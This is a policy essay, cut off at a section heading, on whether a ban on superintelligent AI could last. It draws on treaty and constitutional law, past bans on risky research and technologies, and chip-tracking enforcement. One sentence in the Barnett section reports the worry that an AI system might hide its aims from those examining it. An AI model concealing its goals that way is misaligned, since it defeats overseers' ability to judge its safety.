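Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so patients as well as scientists could complain about an AI ban. Under Article 4, limits on these rights must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the rights.

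The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets this to mean that a government must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim, and that the measure's burden may not outweigh its benefit. Limits on the content of research need an especially strong justification. A compute threshold restricts the means of research more than its content, but a ban on publishing training methods would need that stronger justification.

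The committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against unacceptable harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Its examples of such harm include threats to human life, irreversible damage and unfairness to future generations, all of which apply to extinction. The committee applies the principle more readily to the use of technology than to research. That distinction is hard to maintain for AI, because training a superintelligence in order to study it also means building it.

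The committee presumes that measures reducing people's existing enjoyment of science are unlawful, and says that any exception should last only as long as necessary, so a permanent ban would be hard to justify. In discussing drug research, the committee observes that governments classified some substances as medically worthless on insufficient evidence, although cannabis, for example, can treat certain epilepsies. It wants states to revise their policies on such substances regularly. By that standard, whether a ban on advanced AI was lawful would depend on whether governments reviewed it periodically.

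No court enforces any of this directly. The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind governments, and the United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

### China

China ratified the covenant in 2001, and Article 47 of its constitution guarantees citizens the freedom to engage in scientific research. But Article 51 forbids them to exercise their freedoms in ways that harm the interests of the state or society, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution. That power belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which also passes laws. Courts therefore could not block a ban on advanced AI or stop the leadership from lifting it a year later. Even the constitution is easy to change. In 2018 the Congress voted 2,958 to two to remove the two-term limit on the presidency.

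### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that acts which try to limit the power of later parliaments "bind not". Every parliament has the same authority as the one before it. If the first parliament could bind all later ones, the choices of voters who died long ago would override those of living voters.

American courts take the same view of ordinary legislation. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, and soon afterwards it banned lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court ruled against the company because a legislature cannot bargain away its successors' power to protect the public. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act included a clause forbidding future Congresses to repeal it, the clause would have no effect. Congress also could not make a binding promise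 to AI companies that no later Congress would ban their work.

Legislatures have occasionally bound their successors to a procedure. In 1929 New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house of its parliament or to repeal the law itself. A new government tried to do both without a referendum, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London ruled against it. The judges relied on an imperial statute that ranked above the state's own laws, whereas only the Constitution ranks above the laws Congress passes. Each chamber of Congress also makes its own rules, so a majority of senators could drop a requirement that two-thirds of them approve any repeal of an AI ban.

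### Writing a ban into a constitution

A constitutional amendment is much harder to undo. In the United States, adopting or repealing one normally takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block a repeal, and the thirteen least populous contain less than 5 percent of the population. An amendment would also remove most objections under the First and Fifth Amendments, since judges could not strike it down for conflicting with older parts of the Constitution.

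The ban on alcohol had all this protection. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919, and it took effect a year later. It was repealed in 1933, three years after its sponsor, Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Drinkers had been ignoring the law for years, and during the Depression governments wanted the tax revenue. Once opinion had changed, the states took less than ten months to ratify the repeal.

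In March 1861, hoping to avoid civil war, Congress tried to go further by proposing an amendment that would have forbidden all future amendments giving it power over slavery in the states. Only a handful of states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

Germany does have clauses that nobody may amend. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects the division of the country into states, their participation in legislation, and the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It does not protect research freedom or Article 20a, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. A two-thirds majority in both chambers could therefore add an AI ban to the Basic Law, as long as the ban respected the protected principles, and a later two-thirds majority could remove it.

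A supporter might argue that protecting human dignity requires the ban because advanced AI could cause human extinction, but this argument would no longer apply if the technology became safe. The protected principle of democracy would also count against a ban that no future majority could lift. It is doubtful that parliament could add a new item to the unamendable list, and Article 146 of the Basic Law recognizes that the German people may one day replace the whole document.

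Unamendable clauses can also fail without an amendment. The constitution of Honduras barred presidents from serving a second term and prohibited any change to that rule. In 2015 judges declared the rule inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

### Treaties without an end date

A treaty of unlimited duration can still let its members leave. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, but a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the convention's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement.

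A government could easily use such a clause in an AI treaty by citing its suspicion that a rival was secretly training a superintelligence as the extraordinary event. Three months is also not much warning, because a large data centre can complete a training run at the Act's threshold in about one month.

The United States has left a treaty of unlimited duration by giving notice. In 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to restrict defences against ballistic missiles. President George W. Bush wanted to build such defences, so in December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice without asking Congress for permission, and the treaty ended the following June. In 1979 the Supreme Court had declined to intervene when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, so a president could probably take the country out of an AI treaty alone.

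The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote, alongside new commitments on disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up considerable leverage by agreeing, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. States that gave up superintelligence in exchange for a share of other AI benefits would have the same reason to want an end date.

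The withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearly identical to the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Other governments have never agreed on whether this was valid. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

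Drafters of an AI treaty could leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not withdraw unless all the other parties agreed, and North Korea is still legally bound by the covenant. An AI treaty without an exit clause would be just as binding in law, but fewer governments would sign it, and a serious breach by one member could still entitle others to suspend it.

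### States that never join

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions.

Members of an AI treaty could lawfully cut off aid to an outsider, end scientific cooperation or refuse to sell it chips. They could also invoke every country's duty not to let activities on its territory seriously damage other countries. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that harmed farms in Washington State. If a government let a company build a machine that endangered everyone, other governments might argue that it had broken this duty and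 respond with measures short of force, but they would have to show that the danger was real.

Military strikes are much harder to justify. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom making clear that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedent for enforcement by force. That strike shows that a powerful state is willing to use force, but not that the law allowed it. The Security Council had not authorised it, and in 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. Iran was also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the strike is weak precedent for using force against countries that never signed a treaty.

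The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack that only force can stop. If premise 1 is true, a training run about to produce superintelligence is more dangerous than any army. But the country running it intends no attack, and may believe that its machine is safe. A government that bombed the data centre would be asking other states to accept a new kind of self-defence, which any state could then use against any technology it feared.

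The Security Council could solve the legal problem, because its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had not signed the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could also require all states to ban superintelligence, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could never enforce a ban against any of them. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

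### How a ban could outlast its reasons

A ban can be indefinite in law, but it lasts only while enough people support it or outsiders enforce it. A determined majority in a powerful country could always lift it, so one generation could not forbid all its descendants to build superintelligence, which is the most extreme fear about a permanent ban. If lifting it meant breaking a treaty, the majority might face consequences, but the law would not stop them.

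A determined majority takes time to form, though, and the ban stays in force until then. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support repeal in half of all two-year Congresses, independently of one another. All three would support it in only one Congress out of eight, so repeal would take 16 years on average. In practice, the three are not independent, and a party that won all three at once could act much sooner, but the example also leaves out the Senate filibuster, which makes repeal slower. If the ban were in a constitution, the wait could be far longer.

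International bodies can be slower still. A 1961 treaty put cannabis under the strictest controls, and UN members removed it from that category only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. Those controls had hindered research that might have shown sooner that the classification was wrong. Ball objects to the exit condition on the grounds that a ban on AI would hinder research in the same way.

The sanctions on Iraq show that a veto can keep a measure in place. The Security Council imposed them in August 1990 with no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could block. The broad trade sanctions lasted until 2003, although France, Russia and China wanted to ease them years earlier. An open-ended Council resolution against superintelligence would let any one of the five permanent members keep it in force. Weaker countries could remain under a ban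 that most of the world opposed, and they would have nobody to appeal to.

Prohibitions can also lose their meaning without being amended. Japan's 1947 constitution provides that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces. Nobody amended the constitution in its first 75 years, but Japan has in effect had all three since 1954, under the name of Self-Defence Forces. A permanent AI ban could erode in the same way if officials kept narrowing the definition of superintelligence. People who fear extinction would find this more worrying than a ban that lasted too long.

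Inertia therefore makes delay in lifting a ban a realistic danger, though a ban is unlikely to last forever. For a 70-year-old with an incurable disease, a ban that takes thirty years to lift is in practice the same as a permanent one. Someone who accepts premise 1 might still welcome inertia as a safeguard against lifting the ban too early.

As a compromise, an AI treaty could follow the original Non-Proliferation Treaty by lasting 25 years and then requiring a majority of its members to decide whether to extend it. No single government could then extend the ban or end it for everyone, though the United States or China could still withdraw before the vote. Supporters would have to persuade a majority again every generation, using whatever evidence had accumulated by then.

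## How earlier bans on research and technology fared

Governments and scientists have halted technologies before, sometimes for a few months and sometimes for decades. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate most jobs, sorted these halts into two groups. The first contains halts that soon ended, such as the 1974 pause in gene splicing, the 2014 pause in American funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and a partial halt to consumer genetic tests in 2013. The second contains halts that laws turned into indefinite bans, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing genes that children would inherit.

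Two of his six examples fit less well than he suggests. The American government has since banned funding for the virus experiments again, and nuclear tests resumed before any treaty made the halt law.

### Gene splicing and dangerous viruses

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a gut bacterium. Some biologists worried that such work might give a harmless microbe the ability to cause cancer, make a toxin or resist antibiotics. *Trust in Science* describes a letter that Berg and ten colleagues published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. The first type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the second joined such self-copying DNA to DNA from animal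 viruses. No law required anyone to comply, but scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004).

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and most of them agreed to resume the experiments under strict guidelines. Paul Berg, who helped organise the meeting, concedes that they had few data to go on. Reassuring evidence came later, from hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, list human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops among the results. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, wrote the guidelines and relaxed many of them as biologists learned more.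 In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards (NIH, 2026).

Asilomar therefore supports Dean Ball's claim that people learn whether a technology is safe by building parts of it. The biologists could risk learning this way because an escaped microbe, however harmful, was very unlikely to kill everyone. Someone who accepts premise 1 thinks AI developers can't assume that humanity would survive a mistake.

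The second halt on Barnett's list concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe to find out what would make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. In 2011 two teams reported making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted this pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing proposals. Critics later accused the NIH of funding such experiments in Wuhan, China, during the pause. The agency answered that the experiments did not meet its definition of the research covered by the pause.

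After a pandemic that many American officials blame on a laboratory, President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited the research, stating that it "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

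The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and prohibits funding only if the work could also do serious harm to society. A project that merely might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding after an independent panel reviews it. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person on an official list. A scientist who fails to report dangerous results may lose federal funding for up to five years, but a company using its own money may carry on. According to a footnote, stopping private research would take a new statute. A president would find it even harder to halt AI training without Congress, because private money pays for nearly all of it.

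The American professional society for microbiologists warns that the new policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government plans to implement the policy in mid-November 2026. In 2023 Barnett could reasonably count the earlier moratorium among those that soon ended, but it now looks more like the first stage of a longer ban.

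### Cloned babies, edited babies and the fourteenth day

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly from an adult sheep's cell. Within months, governments began to ban the cloning of human babies, and in 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, although several states did. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but it offered no proof, and nobody has shown that a human clone exists. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biological difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lack of a confirmed human clone.

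Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child passes the change on. Germany outlawed it in 1990, long before anyone could do it well. From 2012 onwards, the CRISPR technique made editing cheap and fairly precise. In December 2015, an international summit in Washington declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus that the use was appropriate. Nearly eleven years later, neither condition has been met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same conditions.

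In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sent him to prison for three years. China then strengthened the ban by making it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

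Congress bans edited babies through a clause in the annual spending law, so the ban expires each year unless it is renewed. Since 2015 the clause has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, but the full committee restored it within weeks, and Congress has kept renewing it. The expiry date has done little to make Congress reconsider the ban, because few legislators want to be responsible for allowing edited babies. Supporters of a 25-year AI treaty with a vote at the end should expect a similar reluctance to lift the ban.

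In 1984 a British committee proposed that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, which is about when it starts to form a body axis and can no longer split into twins. Parliament made this law in 1990, and other countries copied it. For a quarter of a century the rule did not restrict scientists in practice, since they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket opposition to research beyond 14 days. Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days in 2024, but the legal limit there is still 14.

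A ban on superintelligence would begin in the same way. Companies would lose little from it while nobody knew how to build superintelligence, so its early years would show almost nothing about whether it could last. The pressure to lift it would start when a company believed its next training run would produce superintelligence.

### Secret weapons, nuclear tests and closed reactors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has 188 member states and no provisions for verification, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it. From the early 1970s, supposedly civilian Soviet institutes employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people,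 and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Imperiale and Casadevall still think the treaty has kept people safe, because there is no documented case in these 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. That is a fair defence of a weapons treaty, since a government can build a weapon and never use it. It is a much weaker defence of a ban on superintelligence. If premise 1 is true, building superintelligence leads to the catastrophe, so a ban that one great power secretly ignored for two decades would have failed completely.

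The halt in nuclear tests started as an informal promise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever made the following month. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Barnett says that the 1958 moratorium was later codified, but leaves out the two years in between when the superpowers were testing again.

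Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best example of a halt to something that was already making money. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Barnett uses this case to show how a temporary measure can become entrenched. But Germany had first legislated a phase-out in 2002, so Merkel was returning to an older policy that her government had relaxed a few months earlier. In 2021 the state agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion over the closures.

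Other countries have abandoned plans to phase out nuclear power. Sweden decided in 1980 to close its reactors by 2010, but that year its parliament allowed new ones to replace them. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but American companies started building hardly any between the late 1970s and 2013. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20 percent. Barnett attributes much of the shortfall to regulators who could keep tightening the rules without an obvious limit. Slower growth in demand, construction delays and cheap gas also contributed, which weakens the American case as evidence about the effects of regulation.

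| Case | Forbidden activity | Who imposed the ban | How long | Who broke it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Scientists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody, according to Berg | Scientists lifted it and adopted guidelines |
| Gain-of-function research | Federal funding for work that makes certain microbes more dangerous | United States government | 2014 to 2017, and again since 2025 | Disputed | Lifted, then reimposed more broadly |
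| Reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned baby | Many governments | Since the late 1990s | No proven case | In force |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Many governments | Since 1990 in Germany, later elsewhere | He Jiankui, 2018 | In force, with tougher penalties in China |
| Embryo research | Growing a human embryo beyond 14 days | Britain and others | Since 1990 in Britain | No known case | In force, but scientists want a longer limit |
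| Biological weapons | Developing, making or storing them | Treaty members | Since 1975 | Soviet Union, until about 1992 | In force |
| Nuclear tests | All tests from 1958, then all except underground ones | United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 to 1961, and since 1963 | Soviet Union, 1961 | The moratorium collapsed, and a treaty followed |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Running reactors | German government | Since 2011, in stages | Nobody | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

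### Why some bans ended

How long a ban lasts seems to depend mostly on its exit condition. The gene-splicing pause and the first gain-of-function pause both ended once somebody had written new procedures, and neither required scientists to show that the work was safe. The summit's conditions for edited babies require that as well as public agreement, and they have kept the ban in place. If AI follows this pattern, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end fairly soon after the new department opened, whereas the moratorium in the *Statement on Superintelligence* might last for decades. This should probably worry people who signed the statement expecting a short delay, though people who accept premise 1 should worry more that the bill's pause will end too soon.

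Commercial value also helps to end a ban, though less reliably. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1976 one of the inventors, the biochemist Herbert Boyer, founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes molecular biologists racing to isolate and clone genes by the early 1980s. The race had already strained the new rules in 1977, when a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA the NIH had not yet approved. The team later destroyed the results. The link between profit and a ban's end fits human cloning, since nobody stood to make that kind of money from cloned babies, but it does not fit Germany's nuclear reactors, which closed despite being worth billions.

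Germany could close its nuclear plants because it had other ways to make electricity. Several of the lasting bans left people a substitute. Couples who cannot have cloned or edited children can often use ordinary fertility treatment, and after the 1963 test ban treaty the nuclear powers went on developing their bombs with underground tests. Aguirre is in effect promising a substitute when he says that people can get nearly everything they want from weaker AI. If he is right, an AI ban is much more likely to last. But if only superintelligence can cure certain diseases, patients and their families will campaign against the ban for as long as it exists.

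Aguirre also lists technologies that humanity has chosen either not to develop or to stop advancing, including cloning, heritable gene editing, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. The last two are poor examples of restraint. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws before giving up the practice, and Soviet institutes worked on advanced biological weapons for years after the Biological Weapons Convention banned them.

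Ease of detection is a better explanation of who cheated than of which bans ended. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads fallout that other countries can measure, so the Soviet Union did not try to hide its return to testing. It could hide its germ weapons because a laboratory that makes them looks much like one that makes vaccines. He Jiankui wanted credit for his work and had prepared videos about the twins, so he was not trying to hide it for long. An AI company that wanted to sell its model would also have to reveal it eventually, but a government that wanted a military advantage would not.

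Berg himself doubted that other fields could repeat the success of the 1975 conference. He thought it worked because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm, acted quickly and settled the question before a permanent opposition had formed. They also had a stake in writing the rules before somebody else did. He expected a similar conference on a question entangled with economic self-interest or irreconcilable values to be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". Some of the loudest warnings about AI also come from people who build it, but in almost every other respect the AI dispute resembles the cases Berg thought would fail.

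### Barnett's estimate for AI

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite halt to advanced AI at between 10 and 50 percent. He defines such a halt as society imposing legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed, predictable end date. By advanced AI he means systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

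Barnett's estimate covers three ways a ban could come about: an explicit prohibition, a temporary halt that governments keep extending (as in Germany), and rules so strict that nobody can comply. It does not assume that governments first agree to a pause, although he also worries that a pause would turn into something longer. A ban that prevents advanced AI from ever existing is a separate possibility, which he does not find particularly plausible.

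He gives two reasons to expect a temporary halt to continue. First, developers may be unable to prove that a system is safe, since it might conceal its aims even from people who examine it closely. Second, computing power would accumulate if a pause stopped training but not chip production. If the stock of chips doubled every year, companies would have 32 times as much computing power after five years. Lifting the pause could then produce a sudden jump in AI ability, and officials who foresaw this might prefer to keep the pause in place. This seems right, and the potential jump would grow the longer they waited.

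Since 2023 the demands have grown much as Barnett predicted, from an open letter asking for a six-month pause to a bill with prison terms. But Congress has not passed the bill, President Trump opposes it, and the companies' own pauses covered only part of their work. This does not refute Barnett's forecast, because three years is too short to observe a delay of more than ten. The forecast would be hard to score even in 2040, since someone would have to know when advanced AI would have arrived without the restrictions. Its range is also so wide that it is difficult to be wrong. Still, for a reader who had assumed that governments would never stop a lucrative technology, the German reactors are a serious reason not to put the chance close to zero.

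### Growth after a halt

Barnett fears that a very long halt would need something like a world police state. Jeffrey Heninger, then at the research group AI Impacts, replied in October 2023 that muddling along is more likely than dystopia. He argues that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government, since nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future. None of these happened. Regulation made reactors too expensive, and the American economy still more than tripled in size over those years.

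Heninger thinks people who work in AI make the same mistake as his imaginary listener. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought there was more than a 50 percent chance that without AI the next century would end in death or decline. Heninger agrees that engineered diseases and failing institutions are real problems, but thinks the risk is far below 50 percent. He notes that the whole information sector, including traditional media, makes up 5.5 percent of the American economy. He suggests that people in San Francisco overestimate the importance of software, as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overestimated the importance of cars.

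He also argues that national rules can stop a technology worldwide because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and suppliers have gathered over decades. Regulation can break up such a cluster, and it rarely reassembles in a country with looser laws. Copying an existing technology is far easier than inventing one, because the design and benefits are already known. It should therefore be easier to prevent the first superintelligence than to stop the tenth. The same reasoning suggests that a low compute threshold would be harder to enforce, since many companies already know how to train models at 10^25 operations.

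Heninger's argument is a good answer to people who say that a world without advanced AI is doomed, but it is a poor measure of the losses from a ban. An economy can grow every year and still be far poorer than it might have been, and he accepts that limits on nuclear power probably slowed American growth. Some of the losses also fall on people who never learn about them. When a country closes reactors and burns more coal as a result, the smoke kills people whose deaths are not recorded as effects of energy policy. Growth figures would also leave out the deaths of patients whose disease advanced AI would have cured.

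Most of the halts he studied have lasted about 50 years, so, as he acknowledges, they offer some evidence about whether the world could go a century without advanced AI, but very little about a thousand years. He argues that a longer halt would depend on persuasion, because an institution survives only if each generation convinces the next that it is worth keeping.

### The cases that are missing

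The eight cases in the table are too few to tell the explanations apart. If an exit condition, a substitute, commercial value and easy detection are each either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also influenced each other. Many of the same scientists and ethicists argued about cloning, edited embryos and the 14-day limit, so these three bans provide less evidence than three independent bans would.

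The choice of examples also reflects hindsight. Heninger drew on his own collection of technologies that societies resisted, which leaves out most of those that nobody managed to stop. Whether a ban counts as temporary can depend on when someone looks, as the gain-of-function moratorium shows.

Above all, none of these bans covered a technology with both the commercial and the military value that governments expect from AI. Reactors and gene splicing made money but offered little advantage in war by the time anyone halted them. Germ weapons had some military value but no market, and the Soviet Union still cheated on the ban for almost two decades. The atomic bomb is the closest match to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, send inspectors, and impose punishments no government could veto. The Soviet Union refused,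 partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Neither man lists this attempt among halted technologies, because the ban never began.

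## Whether a ban could be enforced for decades

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, because every bomb needs one or the other, and for the large plants that produce them. AI has a similar bottleneck in the specialised chips that a company needs to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Officials can count these chips, although they can't see ideas for better algorithms.

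### Few chipmakers and large buildings

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips require, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. A secret factory seems unlikely for some years, because plants that make such chips are too big and complicated to hide.

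The chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch has identified sites that hold about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

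Large sites are fairly easy to find. The 10,000 H100s that could reach the Act's threshold in a month draw about ten megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes, and need heavy cooling equipment. Small sites are harder to find because they look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail, and they can't rule out that a determined government could hide even a large site. However, they rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. If inspectors controlled all new production, they would have to do most of this searching only once, when the ban began, though each year of delay before the ban gives them more chips to find.

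### What inspectors could do already

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology for each one is. It grades 15 as facing no technical obstacle, 12 as needing considerable work, and eight as lacking even a working prototype. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett who forecast an indefinite halt.) The table gives the main measures.

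| Purpose | Ready now | Needs considerable work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Controlling chip factories | Watching for new factories, shutting factories down | Inspecting factories, restricting their equipment | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
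| Controlling how people use chips | Compute thresholds, controls at data centres | Chips that run models but can't train them efficiently | Controls built into chips, limits on home computers |
| Watching developers and models | Mandatory reports, outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | In-house auditors, better security for model weights | Automated auditors, models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
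| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers | Defining the forbidden research, monitoring researchers' work | None listed |

A ban that started tomorrow would depend more on inspectors than on technology built into chips. Inspectors would stay at each declared data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure electricity use and network traffic. To check what a company claimed to have run, they could rerun part of the job and compare the results. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off, which is simple to verify.

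Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be enough for every site inspectors know about. That is plausible, but switching off chips would also shut down the chatbots and other programs people already use. They also leave out how the United States and China would check on each other. Neither government will want foreign inspectors in data centres that hold its military or commercial secrets. Controls built into the chips would make many inspections unnecessary, so the lack of a prototype is a serious gap.

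Location tracking has advanced since 2025. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a system in which a chip exchanges signals with servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and each server. CSET considers this feasible at a "non-trivial cost", with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings.

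On 30 November Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of Epoch's world total.

The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the requirements potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que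 sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would help officials locate a smuggled chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

American officials want these tools mainly to keep chips out of China. To enforce a ban, they would also have to know what the chips at approved sites were doing, including those owned by American companies.

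### How a fixed threshold weakens

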